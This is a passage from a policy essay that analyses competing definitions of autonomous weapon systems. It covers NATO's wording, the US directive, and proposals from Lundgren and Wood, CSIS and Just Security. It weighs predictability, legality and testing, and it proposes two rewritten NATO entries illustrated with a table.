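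This improves on NATO's phrase because an engineer can check whether software changes its own rules without having to predict what it will do. But adaptation explains only some surprises. The planner still can't say where the search aircraft with fixed software will be at minute fifty.

### Unlawful by wording

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) think a definition should suit its purpose. A geneticist might define a yellow Labrador by its species, breed and coat-colour genes, and a hunter as a dog that retrieves birds, and both would be right. For a basic definition that everyone can share, they want accuracy, usefulness, and wording that both scientists and outsiders can accept. They also want it to be neutral, meaning that it should not prejudge later debates, guarantee that the things it describes don't exist yet (as Britain's 2017 definition nearly did),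 or tie a technology to one use, such as attacking people.

They consider a definition prejudicial if it makes a system impossible to control, adequately understand or sufficiently predict. In their view, Taddeo and Blanchard's definition does this. Lawyers could not establish that such a weapon would be lawful, as Article 36 requires, and because it might be unpredictable, nobody could direct it or limit its effects, as Article 51 requires. A government that accepted the definition would have to conclude that it must ban these weapons, so the definition would settle the debate about a ban in advance.

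Much of this criticism doesn't hold, because the words "may also" make changes to the transition rules optional, so a weapon with fixed software can meet the definition. The definition requires only changes of internal state, which are common. An air-defence battery changes its internal state whenever it updates the track of an incoming missile, and that alone doesn't make it unlawful. Even a weapon that learns can have predictable effects. The armed search aircraft could learn a better order in which to search its strips while its target recogniser stayed unchanged. Lundgren and Wood call deploying a system with these capabilities "fundamentally illegal", but elsewhere they write more cautiously that weapons that learn in service "likely would be illegal".

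The clause about changing the rules creates a different problem for Taddeo and Blanchard. If such changes are optional, the clause doesn't help decide which weapons are autonomous. If they are required, the definition excludes the search aircraft with fixed software, and the criticism about legality becomes much stronger. They present adaptability as essential to the debate, which suggests that they wanted a stronger clause than "may" allows. Lundgren and Wood add that Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of autonomous weapons assume continuous learning.

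Like "may also", NATO's "potentially" both weakens and protects the definition. If "potentially" makes unpredictability optional, an autonomous system in NATO's sense can be fully predictable. The entry also describes only the course of action as potentially unpredictable, whereas Article 51 concerns an attack's targets and effects. NATO's wording therefore doesn't make anything unlawful.

NATO's definition could still prejudice debate in a milder way. According to British doctrine, the unpredictability of fully autonomous weapons would put off rational commanders, and readers who have just seen the definition may accept this too easily. This is weak evidence of harm, though, because the ministry had rejected such weapons before it adopted NATO's wording.

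The objection that a definition makes autonomous weapons illegal by its wording applies best to China's 2018 list, which includes killing regardless of targets. But China later used the list to describe weapons it considers unacceptable, and a definition written for a ban can reasonably describe something unlawful. Using the same definition to decide what "autonomous weapon" means in general is a problem.

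### A base definition with slots

Lundgren and Wood instead propose two base definitions, to which people can add qualifiers. They define an autonomous system as a machine-based system that, when activated and working properly, "can identify and pursue (sets of) processes without contemporaneous human input". Those processes must further a goal, task or mission set by a human deployer. They define an autonomous weapon system as a machine-based weapon system that, under the same conditions, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time.

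The term "machine-based" excludes sheepdogs and infantry platoons, which NATO's wording comes close to including. Armies have used animals as weapons, and during the Second World War American researchers studied whether bats could carry incendiary devices to Japan. The phrase "if properly functioning" keeps a broken weapon in the category, so a rule about autonomous weapons still applies when a sensor fails. The base definition also gives an aircraft the same label whatever its task on a particular flight. Under Taddeo and Blanchard's wording, an armed search aircraft sent only to report would arguably not be an autonomous weapon until someone switched it to attack mode.

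The base definitions are deliberately broad. The waypoint aircraft arguably meets the definition of an autonomous system, since it pursues a mission alone and determines when to go home. Lundgren and Wood accept this because they treat autonomy as a sliding scale and expect people to add details. Their qualifiers include the level of autonomy, the functions it covers, whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal, and whether it attacks people or objects. Other qualifiers cover swarms, electronic warfare and cyber-attacks. They suggest using a US targeting sequence to specify functions: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

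Predictability is not on their list, but they describe the list as incomplete, and they already allow a qualifier for learning in service. A qualifier for predictability would have to name the observer, the thing predicted and the conditions. The armed search aircraft might then be:

> an anti-materiel weapon system, autonomous in finding, tracking and engaging targets, [whose trained operators can predict over farmland what type of object it will attack, but not its route]

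The words in brackets can change while the rest stays the same. If tests in the mountains showed that the aircraft often confused masts with radars, the qualifier for mountain flights would have to include that finding. A treaty could ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict without implying that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for being specific in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They sort military AI by what it does, from processing intelligence to controlling swarms, and argue that a criticism of one type doesn't always apply to another. For example, if a language model recommends a nuclear strike in one run and restraint in the next, that isn't evidence of whether a route planner is predictable.

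The drawback is that people shorten long definitions. A British doctrine writer left out the word "potentially", and a diplomat could likewise leave out the whole bracketed text. That would leave the base definition, which Lundgren and Wood themselves consider too broad for most purposes.

### The same aircraft with a better simulator

If a system must be unpredictable to count as autonomous, an aircraft can stop being autonomous when its owner learns more about it, just as it can when a commander shrinks its search box. Suppose an air force starts with the 3 bits of uncertainty from the trials with eight equally likely routes. It then locates every transmitter in the box and builds a simulator that predicts the route correctly on 95% of flights. If the other seven routes share the remaining 5% equally, the uncertainty falls to about 0.43 bits. The aircraft and its software haven't changed,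 but under this definition the aircraft is now close to being automated. An ally that flies the same aircraft without the simulator would still have an autonomous one.

An enemy's weapons are even harder to classify by unpredictability. In February 2025, according to Just Security, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. That reported ability is a reason to call it autonomous, but its unpredictability is not, because Ukrainian defenders who haven't seen the flight plan could be just as unable to foresee the route of a drone that follows fixed waypoints.

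NATO could name a standard observer, such as an operator who has finished the normal training and read the mission plan. The law of war similarly judges commanders by what they knew or should have known. Allies with the same training course would then classify a system the same way. But a longer course could still change an aircraft's classification from autonomous to automated.

The word "potentially" doesn't solve the problem either. If it means that the aircraft might surprise someone, the waypoint aircraft qualifies too, because it would surprise a pilot who hadn't seen its plan. If it means that even an observer with every input and unlimited computing power might fail to predict what the aircraft will do, software that always gives the same output for the same inputs doesn't qualify, however strange its routes look to the operator.

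An air force that can predict its aircraft well could reasonably face lighter scrutiny under rules about surprise, such as how much airspace to close. But the label "autonomous" usually triggers other rules too. If an armed aircraft selects its own targets, buying a simulator to predict its behavior doesn't change the question of whether a human should approve them.

### Calling a product automated

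A maker that wants to avoid scrutiny can describe a route planner as a long list of rules and, under NATO's definition of "automated", can also choose which outcome to call predictable. In discussing definitions with high thresholds, Taddeo and Blanchard warn that people then class autonomous systems with the more familiar "automatic" ones and never consider the ethical and legal problems that autonomous systems pose.

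The incentive can also work the other way. If a ministry has money for autonomy, a contractor may advertise the waypoint aircraft as "autonomous". Just Security notes that defence contractors often describe products in whatever terms win contracts, even when this makes it harder for soldiers to know how the products work.

No definition removes these incentives completely. Under the US directive, a force can keep a capable weapon in the semi-autonomous category by requiring an operator to choose each target. But it then has to assign an operator, and an inspector can check whether that person is choosing the targets. A maker can call an aircraft predictable without committing anyone to a task. It helps if an authority assigns the label after its own tests, and if the rules depend on functions, such as selecting a target, that a maker can't remove by renaming the product.

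### Rewording the US directive

The US definition has no clause about predictability. Two proposals published in 2026 would not add one, though both would affect what people have to predict. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes the current version of the directive as the first major update since 2012. Yearly reviews have now been ordered, so a contract that uses the directive's terms will need to specify the version.

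Just Security would keep the existing categories but have the Pentagon specify how closely an operator must define a "specific target group". It doesn't propose a figure, but a hypothetical time limit can be applied to its example of the scattering tanks. After 20 minutes at 30 km/h, the tanks could be anywhere within 10 km of where scouts saw them, an area of about 314 km². If the directive required drones to attack within five minutes of the sighting, the tanks could have gone only 2.5 km, and the area would be about 20 km². The smaller area would contain far fewer other vehicles, so the operator could predict much better what the drones would hit.

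Such a limit would also move some weapons into a different category. A drone that flies at 160 km/h covers about 13 km in five minutes. If it were launched from further away, it would count as autonomous and might need senior approval. That seems right, because the operator would know less about what would be there when the drone arrived.

Just Security also calls for the directive to specify how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, but leaves the classification to the Pentagon. If an agent only proposes plans, the commander knows which plan the force will follow, but may know only the goal if the agent also carries out the plan and revises it along the way.

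CSIS proposes a larger change. Its definition covers "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether inside a munition or in software that commands munitions. The weapon could then be the whole software-run chain from sensor to strike, and testers would have to establish that the chain, as well as each drone, functions as anticipated.

Suppose software assigns ten armed aircraft to ten radars that a commander has listed. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to pair them, so nobody could guess the assignment, but the commander could still predict that all ten radars would come under attack. If the software also picks the targets, the commander can no longer predict what will be attacked. CSIS's definition would put software that picks the targets under the directive even if every aircraft flew where the software sent it.

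Testing such a chain would be hard. CSIS reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and needs common software to coordinate them. Testing every pair of types once would take 79,800 tests, and one new type would add 400 more. Testers would have to test only a sample of pairs, or rely on limits that apply no matter which drones are connected, such as a fixed list of targets.

CSIS's definition should also say "any machine-based agent" instead of "any agent", because a soldier is an agent who can select and engage targets without further intervention. CSIS describes the scope as any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is much broader than its definition and could include software that schedules ammunition deliveries. The definition is the better guide because it keeps the directive focused on who chooses the target.

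### Two ways to rewrite NATO's entry

Simply deleting "optimal but potentially unpredictable" from NATO's entry would leave only the unexplained word "decides" to separate autonomous systems from automated ones, so a version without the phrase needs something in its place. It could borrow from Canada and from Lundgren and Wood:

> **Version A:** a machine-based system that can compose and carry out its own course of action, using stored knowledge and current data, toward goals and within limits that people have set

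The other version keeps unpredictability but specifies what is unpredictable and to whom. Its model is the British definition of 2017, which separated overall activity from individual actions:

> **Version B** is version A plus the clause "its trained operators can predict that it will stay within those limits, but may be unable to predict its individual steps."

The table applies both to the running example.

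| Aircraft | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint aircraft | Not autonomous: a planner composed its route | Not autonomous, for the same reason |
| Search aircraft over farmland | Autonomous | Autonomous: it reliably stays in the box, but its turns are hard to foresee |
| Search aircraft with a simulator that predicts 95% of its routes | Autonomous | Autonomous: "may be unable" doesn't require surprise |
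| Search aircraft under jamming that shifts its estimated position | Autonomous | Not autonomous: operators can't predict that it will stay in the box |
| Search aircraft that can redraw its own box | Not autonomous: people no longer set its limits | Not autonomous, for the same reason |

Under Version A, an inspector can test the aircraft by giving it an unfamiliar box and checking whether it produces a route that nobody loaded. The result doesn't depend on the operator's training or on a simulator. But an officer who reads only this entry won't learn that the route may be a surprise. The waypoint aircraft with fifty extra rules also remains a borderline case, because people can disagree about when following rules becomes composing a route.

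Version B is more useful to someone planning a flight because it separates the limits, which other pilots can rely on, from the turns, which they can't. Its defect, shown in the fourth row, is that the aircraft loses the label when it becomes most dangerous. If a ministry required special approval for autonomous aircraft, a maker could argue that an unreliable one didn't need it. Both versions also exclude an aircraft that can redraw its own box, which France would call fully autonomous if it were armed. A ministry that wanted to ban such aircraft would have to name them separately.

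Removing the promise about limits from version B would fix the fourth row, but the remaining clause, that operators "may be unable" to predict individual steps, wouldn't exclude anything. Under NATO's drafting manual, useful information of that kind goes in a note. NATO could therefore adopt version A and add a note that trained operators may be unable to predict the system's individual steps, and that how well they can predict them depends on their information and the conditions. The jammed aircraft would then still be autonomous and still need the special approval.
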